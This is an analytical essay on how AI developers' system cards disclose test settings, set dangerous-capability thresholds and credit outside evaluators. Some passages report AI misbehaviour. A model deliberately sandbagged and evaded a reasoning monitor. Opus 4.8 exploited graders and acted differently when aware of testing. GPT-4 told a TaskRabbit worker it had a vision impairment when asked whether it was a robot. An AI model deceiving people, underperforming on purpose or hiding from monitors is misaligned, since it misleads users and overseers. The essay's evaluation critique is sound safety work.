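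In 2023, the gap in disclosure was in the dangerous-capability sections, which reported experts' impressions and so had hardly any test settings to disclose. By 2026, those sections reported tests with far more settings than a five-example exam. The table covers two benchmark results from 2023 and five dangerous-capability tests from 2026.

| Test | Prompt and tools | Attempts and budget | Version and safeguards | Could an outsider repeat it? |
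|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU, 2023 | Five worked examples | Not in the table | Base model, before safety training | Roughly: public questions, but customers got a different version |
| Gemini Ultra, MMLU, 2023 | Chain of thought with fallback; also five examples | 32 samples for the first | Post-trained version marked only for other tests | Not at the time, because Google had yet to release Ultra |
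| Opus 5, ExploitBench | Benchmark authors' harness, with and without nudges | Five trials, 300 turns, 12 hours | Production safeguards off | Largely, with Anthropic's permission to switch safeguards off |
| Opus 5, RNA design | Minimal prompt, Python libraries, a GPU | Eight attempts, two hours, one million tokens | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | No: unpublished sequences |
| Astra, ExploitGym | Offline, with no new software packages | No time limit; a token cap, without its size in the text | Not specified | Partly: public benchmark, unknown cap |
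| Astra, 60 laboratory questions | Methods not named | Not in the text | Safety-trained model, with refusals counted both ways | No: private questions |
| Astra, attacks on a browser and an operating system | OpenAI's Codex harness, web access, up to 64 subagents | 41 hours for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system | Not specified | No: unnamed targets |

Anthropic gives the fuller account of the two. It ran Opus 5 in two ways on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In the first, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the second, the harness told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success. The average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps towards a complete attack, which shows that stopping early had lowered Opus 5's score only slightly. Apollo Research had asked in 2024 for this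 kind of reporting, with scores from more than one set-up.

Anthropic went further in describing a test of whether Opus 5 could predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Opus 5 attempted the task under five conditions: with reasoning alone, with a ready-made protein model, and with each of three datasets for training its own model. Each condition had eight attempts, 24 hours, one graphics processor and two million tokens. Readers can compare the conditions to see how much each resource helped.

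This openness has limits. For details of its long virology tasks, Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards. It also reports that it used no custom scaffold designed to raise the score on ExploitBench. That disclosure is useful, but a determined attacker with a better scaffold might get further than Opus 5 did in the test.

The more settings a shared benchmark has, the harder it is to compare companies' results. OpenAI also ran ExploitBench, and Astra scored 100%, against 78% for Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's card. But OpenAI pooled everything Astra achieved over five attempts at each flaw, and gave full credit if any attempt ended with the model running its own code on the target. Anthropic pooled three attempts chosen at random. Extra attempts can raise a pooled score but can't lower it, so although Astra may well be the stronger attacker, readers can't tell by how much from these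 two scores. On ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of the same kind, Anthropic gave its models two or six hours, while OpenAI limited Astra by tokens.

Refusals cause a similar problem. On SecureBio's virology questions, Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. SecureBio ran the test itself on a pre-release version, left out the questions that Astra refused, and got 57.8%. Opus 5's best score was 59%. Even if both companies used the same answer format, whether Opus 5 beats Astra depends on how refusals are handled.

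OpenAI used a helpful-only model for some of its harder biology tests, which removes most of the doubt about whether refusals lowered the scores. On a test of how well new coronaviruses enter cells, the ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, so refusals don't explain why Astra stayed below the threshold of 0.75. For the four easier tests, OpenAI instead adjusted the ordinary model's score by counting every refusal as a correct answer. This is cautious because it can't make the model look safer than it is, but it left a 27-point range on the 60 laboratory questions that a helpful-only run would have narrowed.

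Elicitation has at least become a standard heading in developers' reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on it, plus sections on elicitation for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. Each is about a page long, in a report of more than 90 pages. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that one company disclosed the "environment and elicitation setup" for its cyber tests, and gives running Bash and Python as an example. Naming the tools helps, but two testers with the same tools can still differ tenfold in how many tokens they let the model use.

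Readers can easily overlook which version of a model was tested. xAI, which is outside the four-company comparison, offers Grok 4.20 in single-agent and multi-agent modes. The tests in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) use the single-agent mode unless the company states otherwise. Customers can therefore buy a configuration that may be more capable than the one used for most of the safety results. By contrast, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subagents in its attacks on the browser and the operating system.

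### OpenAI's advice and OpenAI's card

OpenAI published its playbook on 29 May 2026, three months before the Astra card. It is the clearest statement by any of the four developers of what a reader should learn about a test. OpenAI starts with the claim a test should support, because different claims need different set-ups. To learn the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest harness and the largest budget that a capable user could plausibly have. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and choose one harness or a small set of harnesses beforehand. To test safeguards, they should build the best attack that the relevant adversary could manage.

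A shared harness makes a comparison between models fair, but it may lack a feature that one model needs and so understate that model's ability. OpenAI accepts this and asks testers to state which kind of claim they are making. It also asks them to call a score a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out. It describes avoidable weak elicitation as "a measurement failure".

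Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about six hours. OpenAI therefore wants testers to report how they looked for cheating, refusals, broken questions, answers learned in training, and deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging").

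The playbook is written for outside evaluators, so OpenAI did not promise to follow it in its own cards. But the reasons it gives apply equally to tests a company runs on its own model. The table compares the playbook's six reporting items with the capability tests in the Astra card.

| What OpenAI asks outsiders to report | What the Astra card gives |
|---|---|
| The claim | Clear: most tests belong to a named danger threshold |
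| The content of the test | Detailed, including who wrote the questions and how many there are |
| The tested system | Uneven: full for a few cyber and biology tests, with tools and model version missing for others |
| The budget | Uneven: hours for the expert-led attacks and estimated costs in some charts, but few stated limits |
| The elicitation methods | Mostly one general sentence |
| The checks on validity | Extensive, including results that embarrass the company |

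The weak part of OpenAI's disclosure is its general statement that it tested "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It doesn't say which methods it tried on each test or what scores they produced, so readers can't tell how much the results depended on the method. The statement would not meet the playbook's standard if an outside evaluator submitted it.

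OpenAI follows its own advice and calls the results a lower bound, adding that more prompting, extra training or longer runs could reveal greater ability. But it also concluded that Astra need not count as "Critical" in biology because the model fell short of the threshold on all four current tests. If those results are a lower bound, they can't show that the model's true ability is also below the threshold.

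The conclusion may still be right. Astra fell far short on three of the four tests, and the helpful-only version did about as badly on those three. Astra came closest on a test of virus shells developed by the company Dyno Therapeutics, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI discloses the data and tools Astra had for that test, including 5,000 labelled examples and web search, but does not give a time limit, token limit or number of attempts. A reader would want those figures to judge whether more effort could have closed the gap. Anthropic supplied all three for its version of the test, which also came from Dyno.

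OpenAI's section on sandbagging is much more forthcoming. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment gives no sign that it underperforms on its own initiative. But even with a complete list of prompts, tools and budgets, readers couldn't be sure that any low score in the card reflects what the model can do.

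### Reasons for withholding settings

Developers give three main reasons for leaving details out, one of which is the risk of misuse. When Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, it used flaws that their makers had not yet fixed, so OpenAI withheld the product names, detailed configurations and methods of attack. That is plainly right, at least until the makers have patched the flaws, but the reason applies to few details. In the same passage, OpenAI disclosed the harness, the effort setting, and the number of subagents and hours, so it evidently did not think these would help an attacker. It is hard to see why disclosing the token cap on a public benchmark, or the number of attempts at a multiple-choice test, would be more dangerous.

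Another reason is contamination. If test questions become public, they can end up in a later model's training data, and the test stops measuring ability. In *Gemini* (2023), Google showed that only a hundred additional training steps on web pages linked to a common-sense test raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, above GPT-4's 92.3% in the same one-example format. Google instead chose 87.8% as its published score, from a version of the test without the leaked material. Anthropic and OpenAI now rely on unpublished laboratory data and private questions for many of their biology tests.

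Developers have good reason to keep test questions and answers secret to avoid contamination, although outsiders then can't repeat the tests without the developer's help. They should still disclose how they ran the tests. Anthropic published the number of attempts, hours and tokens for its RNA test while keeping every sequence private. A developer could also release one or two retired questions with the exact prompt around them, which would show readers the format with little harm to the test.

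The last reason, competition, is partly persuasive. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the model's size, training data and training method. Those details concern how OpenAI built GPT-4, and it still listed the number of examples in each benchmark prompt. A company might fairly want to protect a harness that took months to build. Even then, it could describe the harness in general terms and report how the model did with an ordinary one. That would be close to the playbook's standard, which sets Codex as the minimum for tests of OpenAI's models.

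These reasons explain little of what is missing. Publishing the number of attempts, the budgets, the model versions and the state of the safeguards would not be dangerous or contaminate the tests, and rivals would learn little from it. Yet no report in the later STREAM audit gave full detail on elicitation. The more likely explanation is that a card covers dozens of tests run by different teams, and someone has to collect the settings before release day.

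Withholding evidence for competitive reasons matters most when a developer's conclusion depends on that evidence. Anthropic decided that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research partly because internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. It publishes only limited amounts of those measures "for competitive reasons". Research productivity is a real trade secret that a rival could learn from, but withholding the data means readers have to take Anthropic's word for that part of its judgement.

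## Whether reports justify what their tests measure

To show that a score has anything to do with biological weapons, a developer has to supply an argument that connects a threat, the ability the threat requires, a test of that ability, a result that would count as dangerous, and a conclusion about the model. The prompts, budgets and margins of error behind the score don't establish that connection, even if the developer reports all of them.

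A hypothetical developer worries about a biology student growing a known virus at home. The student's experiments will fail at first, so the developer decides to test the model's troubleshooting ability. It writes 100 questions about failed experiments and will treat the model as dangerous if it outscores working virologists. The model scores lower, and the developer announces that it is safe.

Every step could be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. The student may get stuck buying materials, long before any experiment fails. The model may do well on questions written by experts but badly when a confused student describes the problem. Virologists may also be the wrong comparison, because a student could learn a great deal from a model somewhat worse than a virologist.

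### What developers supplied in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, developers named the threats they tested for and stated their conclusions, but explained little about how they reached them. Meta's Llama 2 paper gave the least detail. Meta wrote that it had tested whether the model could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and that the findings were marginal, but it did not describe the tests.

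OpenAI did better in GPT-4's system card. It explained that information is only one of several things someone needs to build such a weapon, and it asked experts to test whether GPT-4 could supply it. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough to build a weapon but could change what people were able to find out. However, it did not say what answers from GPT-4 would have led it to a different conclusion.

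The table compares that argument with two from 2026. One is OpenAI's case for treating GPT-6 Astra as "High" risk in biology. The other comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 predecessor of Mythos 5.2.

| Link | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | People seeking weapons of mass destruction | Novices making known biological threats | A well-resourced team making a new kind of weapon |
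| Ability | Supplying information that is hard to find | Practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Replacing a world-leading specialist |
| Test | Experts question the model | Four scored tests | Two automated tests, plus exercises with experts |
| Dangerous result | None | A score for each test | A score for the automated tests, none for the exercises |
| Conclusion | Not enough on its own to build a weapon | Treated as High | Below the threshold |

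The row for dangerous results has changed most since 2023. In its Mythos 5.1 entry, the exercises that decided the outcome had no stated cut-off, which is the main weakness of the 2026 reports.

### One virology test, two answer formats

How well a test measures an ability can depend on something as small as the instructions for answering. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, uses multiple-choice questions with images. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single answer to each question. When they had to choose all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the single-answer scores would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology.

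To choose a single answer, a model only has to find the most plausible option, which it can do by eliminating the others. To choose all the correct answers, it has to judge each option separately. Random guesses are also less likely to be right. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time in the single-answer format and about 3% of the time if any combination of options could be correct.

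The stricter format also magnifies small differences. If every question had five options and a model judged each one independently, o3's score of 44% would mean that it judged about 85% of the options correctly, and o1's 35% would mean about 81%. The nine-point gap in their scores could therefore come from a gap of about four points in their accuracy on single options. That would still be a real improvement, but the nine-point gap isn't a direct measure of the difference in virological ability.

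Comparisons with people have to use the same format too. Anthropic gives the experts' average on the test as 22.1%. The experts had to choose all the correct answers, so the fair comparison is with o3's 44%, which is about twice as high. Comparing their average with the 59% would overstate the model's lead.

Anthropic had a milder form of the problem in 2026, when it updated its version of the test so that newer models could think before answering. Claude Opus 5 had scored 59% on the old version and Claude Mythos 5 had scored 56%. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic disclosed both sets of scores and said that it did not consider the differences meaningful. That is a sensible reading, and it implies that a gap of three or four points on this test is too small to show which model is more dangerous.

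Both formats share a harder problem, which is that the model chooses from a list of options where an expert has already marked one or more as correct. Someone whose cell culture has died has no such list. The test may still track how useful a model is in a laboratory, but a developer needs evidence from people doing laboratory work to show that it does.

### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

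In reporting on o3, OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, asked how OpenAI knew that o3 couldn't already do this. OpenAI reported four biology tests. It described the first as close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why those results meant "on the cusp", or what results would have shown that a model could already give novices meaningful help.

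He complained that Google DeepMind gave too little context. It shared results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision was based on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, this proves little, because Anthropic thought that Opus 4 itself might have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on a biology benchmark, without mentioning that, when assessing an earlier model, it had called the same benchmark too saturated to rule out danger.

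He made an exception for Google's cyber results, which he thought were low enough to suggest that the model was safe, although Google hadn't said what its thresholds were. His objection was mainly to how developers explained high scores. A low score on a reasonable test needs little explanation, but developers have a lot to explain when a model outscores experts, which had happened often by 2025.

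Meta ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities partly because its model did badly on certain tests. Other researchers repeated those tests with better elicitation, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still didn't think the model was dangerous, but he thought Meta had been right by luck. The same approach to testing could miss dangerous capabilities in a later model.

He mainly asked companies to report their results, explain how they interpret them, and say what would change their minds, which he wrote "should be easy." OpenAI has since done much of this in the Astra card by stating cut-offs, most of which come from experts' scores on the same questions. OpenAI still has to argue that a model that beats an expert on a written test could help a novice in a laboratory, but readers can at least see where that argument is needed.

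### The tests that Mythos 5.1 passed

Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons rather than known ones. Anthropic says a model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Its test case is a well-resourced team that uses the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

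This threshold is demanding and unusually clear about who is doing what. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic also gives a rationale and a "benchmark of notable capability" for each of its two automated CB-2 tests, the RNA-design and virus-shell tests that it also gave Opus 5. On the RNA test, Anthropic calls the result notable if the model's average score beats three-quarters of the human participants, and it sets a second mark at the best participant's score. On the virus-shell test, the mark is the score of an existing protein model used in the simplest way.

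Mythos 5.1 passed the first mark on the RNA test and the only mark on the virus-shell test, but Anthropic concluded that it was below CB-2. That conclusion is consistent with the scores because Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A model that can't design sequences probably can't replace a specialist who does, so a low score would have been reassuring. Once a model has passed, the developer needs other evidence for its safety argument.

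For Mythos 5.1, that evidence came from specialists in biological and chemical weapons defence. They worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Anthropic plots every rating, so readers can see how much the experts disagreed.

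Anthropic then listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model rarely came up with original ideas, and it tended to converge on the same design however people prompted it.
- It accepted whatever framing the user gave it and was too optimistic about its own plans.
- It sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers that it cited.
- It misjudged how much detail a protocol needed and ignored constraints such as limited laboratory space.

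In this list, Anthropic comes closer than anywhere else in the card to saying what would change its mind. If a future model had none of the four weaknesses, Anthropic would presumably have to find that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic carried over two of the weaknesses from its assessment of Mythos 5 and added the other two after testing Mythos 5.1. If it can add new reasons for placing a model below the threshold after each round of testing, then fixing the old weaknesses doesn't commit it to finding that a model has crossed.

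Another problem is that the experts generally used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspects its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the final model and that the issue modestly lowers its confidence. Since the decision is based on these weaknesses, a reader would want to know how much better the final model was.

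Another exercise described in the card points the other way. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, gave five biologists 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop fungus, each with the model and an expert in using it. Two had expertise in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist beat one of the specialists on every measure.

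Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap, and Anthropic agreed. That closely resembles substituting for scarce expertise, but it doesn't settle whether the CB-2 threshold was met, partly because the exercise didn't make the comparison the threshold calls for. The standard in CB-2 is the few best experts in the world, and the specialists in the exercise had doctorates but were not necessarily in that group.

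*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably did not cross CB-2 but objects to how heavily the decision depended on subjective judgements by possibly fewer than ten experts. It also questions the RNA test, in which people had two or three hours and the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. With a larger budget, Mythos 5.1 might have passed the second mark.

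### From expert ratings to a decision on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a larger exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Each scenario had 16 participants and, again, a 16-hour limit.

| Evidence | Result | What a reader would need to interpret it |
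|---|---|---|
| Feasibility of the reports, rated by graders | No report so far above 3 out of 10; the best one came from phage experts | The rating of a world-leading specialist's report |
| Time to reproduce the work without the model, estimated by graders | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | The time that a team without the model really takes |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 | The results of a team that tried |
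| Comments on the model | Strong at reviewing literature and computation, poor at judging what was new or important | How often these errors spoiled a plan |

The time estimates look alarming. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders thought the model had made the teams about seven and a half times faster. The figure for Opus 5.5 implies a speed-up of about four times. If the scenarios and graders were comparable, the speed-up nearly doubled between two models released within a couple of months of each other.

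But CB-2 is not about speed, since a team that produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of fifteen has not replaced a specialist. The feasibility ratings are much more relevant, and the highest, 3 out of 10, supports Anthropic's conclusion. The best report came from a team that already knew the field, which also supports the conclusion, though one team is weak evidence that expertise still made the difference.

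The score of 3 is hard to interpret because there is nothing to compare it with. A leading specialist might have scored 9, which would put the teams far behind, or might also have scored 3 because nobody can write a feasible plan in 16 hours. The teams also reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which were not necessarily the model's fault. Such problems can lower a score without making the underlying model any less capable, and someone with more time could work around them.

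Mowshowitz asked what result would have reversed the decision, writing, "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." A feasibility rating of 5 might have been enough, or 8, or a 5 from a team of generalists. More broadly, he argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a somewhat stronger model has crossed a line.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on biology but rejected the one on AI research, and he thought Anthropic's method usually led to good decisions. He feared a long series of modest improvements, none of which would seem to call for action. At some point somebody will find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he was not convinced that this method would catch it in advance. Without a stated trigger, Anthropic can place each new model below the line because it is only a little better than the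 last one, which was also below it.

Anthropic could base a trigger on its own definition. It could give the same defensive problem to a few world-leading specialists working without the model, have graders rate all the reports without knowing who wrote them, and announce beforehand that the threshold is crossed if the generalists with the model do as well. Such specialists are scarce by definition, so the comparison would be small and expensive. A cheaper trigger would be a set number of 4s on the scale the weapons experts already use, since a 4 means insight at the level of a world-leading expert. As of Mythos 5.1, no expert had rated any model that highly.

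### Whether a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it

Unlike the tests discussed so far, which measure what a model can do, alignment evaluations are meant to measure how it tends to behave in ordinary use, for example whether it deceives users or cheats at tasks. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

A close reading of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026 centred on whether the card justified what its tests measure. Anthropic found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in its written reasoning about how to satisfy an automated grader instead of doing the task as intended. When Anthropic decoded the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes, it found signs that the model was aware of grading in about 5% and was exploiting this awareness in about 0.5%. The percentages are not strictly comparable, and Anthropic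 considered some of the 0.5% benign. Still, they suggest that a monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss many such cases.

In one experiment, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and deception and cooperation with misuse rose moderately. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that awareness of a test may make the model a little more honest and thorough. The critic replied that, if so, part of the honesty Anthropic measured will disappear when the test ends. But suppressing one meaningless pattern reduced the model's spoken awareness of tests by about as much, so perhaps the awareness had nothing to do with the change in behaviour. In that case the experiment can't reassure anyone, because it didn't isolate the effect of test awareness.

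The critic also objected to the judges. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised training transcripts from its successor, Opus 4.8, and scored how well the newer model followed Anthropic's principles. Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, and found no large effect. This check for favouritism can't detect a blind spot that both models have because they came from the same training process. The critic concluded that Anthropic was more confident in places than its methods allowed, but not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

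Anthropic has since measured more of the problem without resolving it. In the Mythos 5.2 card, it reports that internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Readers therefore don't know in which direction to adjust the results.

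Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, at least lays out the company's argument on misalignment in a form that people can challenge. It includes eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient". An outsider who rejects one of the claims can work out which conclusions depend on it. The biology decisions would benefit from being laid out the same way.

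However, numbering the claims doesn't make them testable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of outside auditors "verifying" safety claims, and that companies and independent researchers should first publish far more of the underlying evidence.

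Distrust of the companies is only part of Cotra's reason. Rival developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy those methods. Scientists outside the industry have different incentives and might draw different conclusions from the same data. And if an outside evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the evaluator was rigorous or friendly to the developer. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR withheld its prompts and code but explained its methods, and she tells careful readers of the report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

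Cotra was writing about loss of control. The case for openness is weaker in biology, where the most informative evidence may be a plan for a weapon. But a developer could publish the ratings, the graders' instructions and the spread of the time estimates without publishing any plans. Anthropic's plot of individual expert ratings for Mythos 5.1 is a small example.

### The case for judging tests together

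Developers reasonably reply to the demand for a decisive test that none exists, and that a collection of imperfect tests can be strong evidence. Anthropic argues that automated tests may miss how general improvements make biological research more productive, and that they don't reproduce the difficulties of a real laboratory. It therefore considers the automated results together with the experts' findings.

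The logic is sound. Suppose that a model unable to replace a specialist would show a telling weakness in 80% of exercises, and a model able to do so would show it in 40%. Seeing the weakness in one exercise doubles the odds that the model lacks the ability, and seeing it in five independent exercises multiplies those odds by 32. Although no single exercise would be very convincing, someone who started at even odds would end up about 97% confident that the model lacks the ability.

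That confidence depends on the five exercises being independent. If they all used the same unusually weak version of the model, or if the same few experts graded them, the five results could provide little more evidence than one, and the confidence would be closer to 67%. Several of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 used the same kind of helpful-only version. A developer that relies on the whole collection should therefore explain what the tests have in common, as well as what each one found.

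The other reply is that fixed cut-offs age quickly. The experts' average on the virology test was once a natural cut-off, but o3 scored twice as high in 2025, and the models of 2026 score higher still. A cut-off can also tie a developer to a test that turns out to be poor. Anthropic had set levels of concern for a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade DNA suppliers' screening. To reach the lower level, a model had to meet every criterion for all ten target viruses with at least one method. Mythos 5.1 did so for only one. The result looked reassuring, but Anthropic had come to doubt the test, which could reject designs that might work and accept others that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. The company plans to drop it.

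Anthropic would have been foolish to let that cut-off decide anything. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's safety framework adopted in February 2026 also puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

This flexibility also lets a developer relax its standards. The June critic noticed that Anthropic had reworded CB-2 by the time of Opus 4.8. The earlier wording was about helping threat actors make and use new weapons. The current wording is about substituting for rare experts, which seems harder to satisfy. Anthropic called the change a clarification. But a model can easily help threat actors without substituting for rare experts, so finding that Opus 4.8 is below the new threshold doesn't show that it was below the old one.

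A developer can avoid most of this without treating any cut-off as permanent. Before each round of testing, it can state what results would change its decision on that model, and afterwards it can explain any change to the standard for the next one. The AI Security Institute asked for roughly this in 2024. A developer that weighs many tests together can do the same by committing in advance to a rule about the whole set, such as a minimum number of exercises in which experts find that the model can't substitute for a specialist.

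Safeguards that start before the threshold also reduce the harm from a wrong decision. Anthropic restricted access to the more advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5, and later of Mythos 5.1, although it had found both models below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites the Mythos 5 decision as evidence that the real decisions happen in the grey area before a threshold. It proposes formal warning levels there, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks to making a weapon. These levels would formalise what Anthropic already does by judgement.

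### What one reader can find

Close reading works best for finding a missing step in a report's reasoning. For example, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had not said what result would change its mind about o3. Anyone with the card could check that claim without access to the model, and OpenAI could refute it by citing a page number. A summary score can easily hide this kind of fault, because a card may have a threshold for every test and still not explain how the company got from the tests to its decision.

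Anthropic's staff may have discussed at length what rating would have worried them, even though they left it out of the card. The omission doesn't show that the decision was wrong, and on biology the critics of the Mythos cards mostly think it was right. Their agreement is only modest support for Anthropic, since they were all reading evidence that Anthropic had selected, but it does suggest that people with no stake in the release found the conclusion plausible.

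A single critic's reading is least reliable as evidence of how common a fault is. Stein-Perlman's "mostly" covers three companies' reports, and he described his examples of weak elicitation as cherry-picked because there was too little public information for a systematic review. Critics also choose which cards to read. Many of the detailed readings are of Anthropic's cards, probably because they contain so much material, whereas a two-page report gives a critic very little to quote. To compare developers fairly, several people have to apply the same questions to every report and check whether their answers agree, as the later STREAM audit tried to do.

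## Outside testers in developers' reports

Much of this criticism would no longer hold if someone other than the developer ran the tests. The 2026 cards credit several outside organisations with doing so, but that credit can mean four different things. The developer may have named the tester. The tester may have had access to the model before release, and to the developer's staff and unpublished results. It may be independent, meaning that neither its income nor its friendships depend on a favourable result. It may also be free to publish what it finds, including findings the developer would rather not release.

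An outside tester can have independence, access to the model or freedom to publish without having the other two. A consultancy paid by the developer might have full access but agree not to publish its findings. A university group might be free to publish whatever it likes about a model it first saw on release day. If a developer writes only that its model underwent external testing, readers can't tell which of these the testers had.

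### ARC and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known outside test of 2023 appears in GPT-4's system card. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then looked at whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down.

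One task was to hire people for small jobs through the website TaskRabbit. When a worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. That exchange became famous, but ARC found overall that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

OpenAI acknowledged that ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could process more text at once and was better at solving problems. It wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. It also warned that taking part in the testing was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans to release the model.

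In March 2023, one developer was already naming its outside tester, describing the tester's access and explaining why the result was weak. The baseline for disclosure was therefore high, although the tester had little access. Meta's Llama 2 paper, published four months later, is closer to what critics complained about. It reports that more than 350 people, including contractors and outside vendors, had tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model, but it doesn't name the vendors.

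### Less access in 2024

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who later criticised the reporting on o3, published a post called *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. He wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Many people in AI safety believed at the time that METR routinely saw new models before release.

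Stein-Perlman found only one more recent case of a developer giving outsiders early access to test for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra with outside groups, apparently including the UK's AI Safety Institute, but it kept the model's safety training and filters on, didn't let the testers fine-tune it, and published none of their results. Stein-Perlman wanted testers to have deeper access than customers would get. If experts can't elicit a dangerous capability from a model without safeguards, customers are unlikely to elicit it once safeguards are added. But experts who test only the safeguarded model may fail simply because they couldn't get past the safeguards.

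An Anthropic employee doubted that any outside group could yet do a full audit, but METR thought developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. METR also wanted to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the laboratories and would raise the alarm if something was wrong.

Later events partly support both sides. When Anthropic let one METR employee examine its monitoring systems for three weeks in March 2026, the employee found holes that Anthropic hadn't known about, so access had been a bottleneck. But three months later, METR ran out of tasks hard enough for Anthropic's newest model.

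### What reports left out about their testers

Knowing who tested a model is not much use to readers unless they also know what the tester could see and who was paying. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked for such details in 20 reports published by developers or outside evaluators between 2023 and early 2025. They scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (a full account) on each of nine kinds of context.

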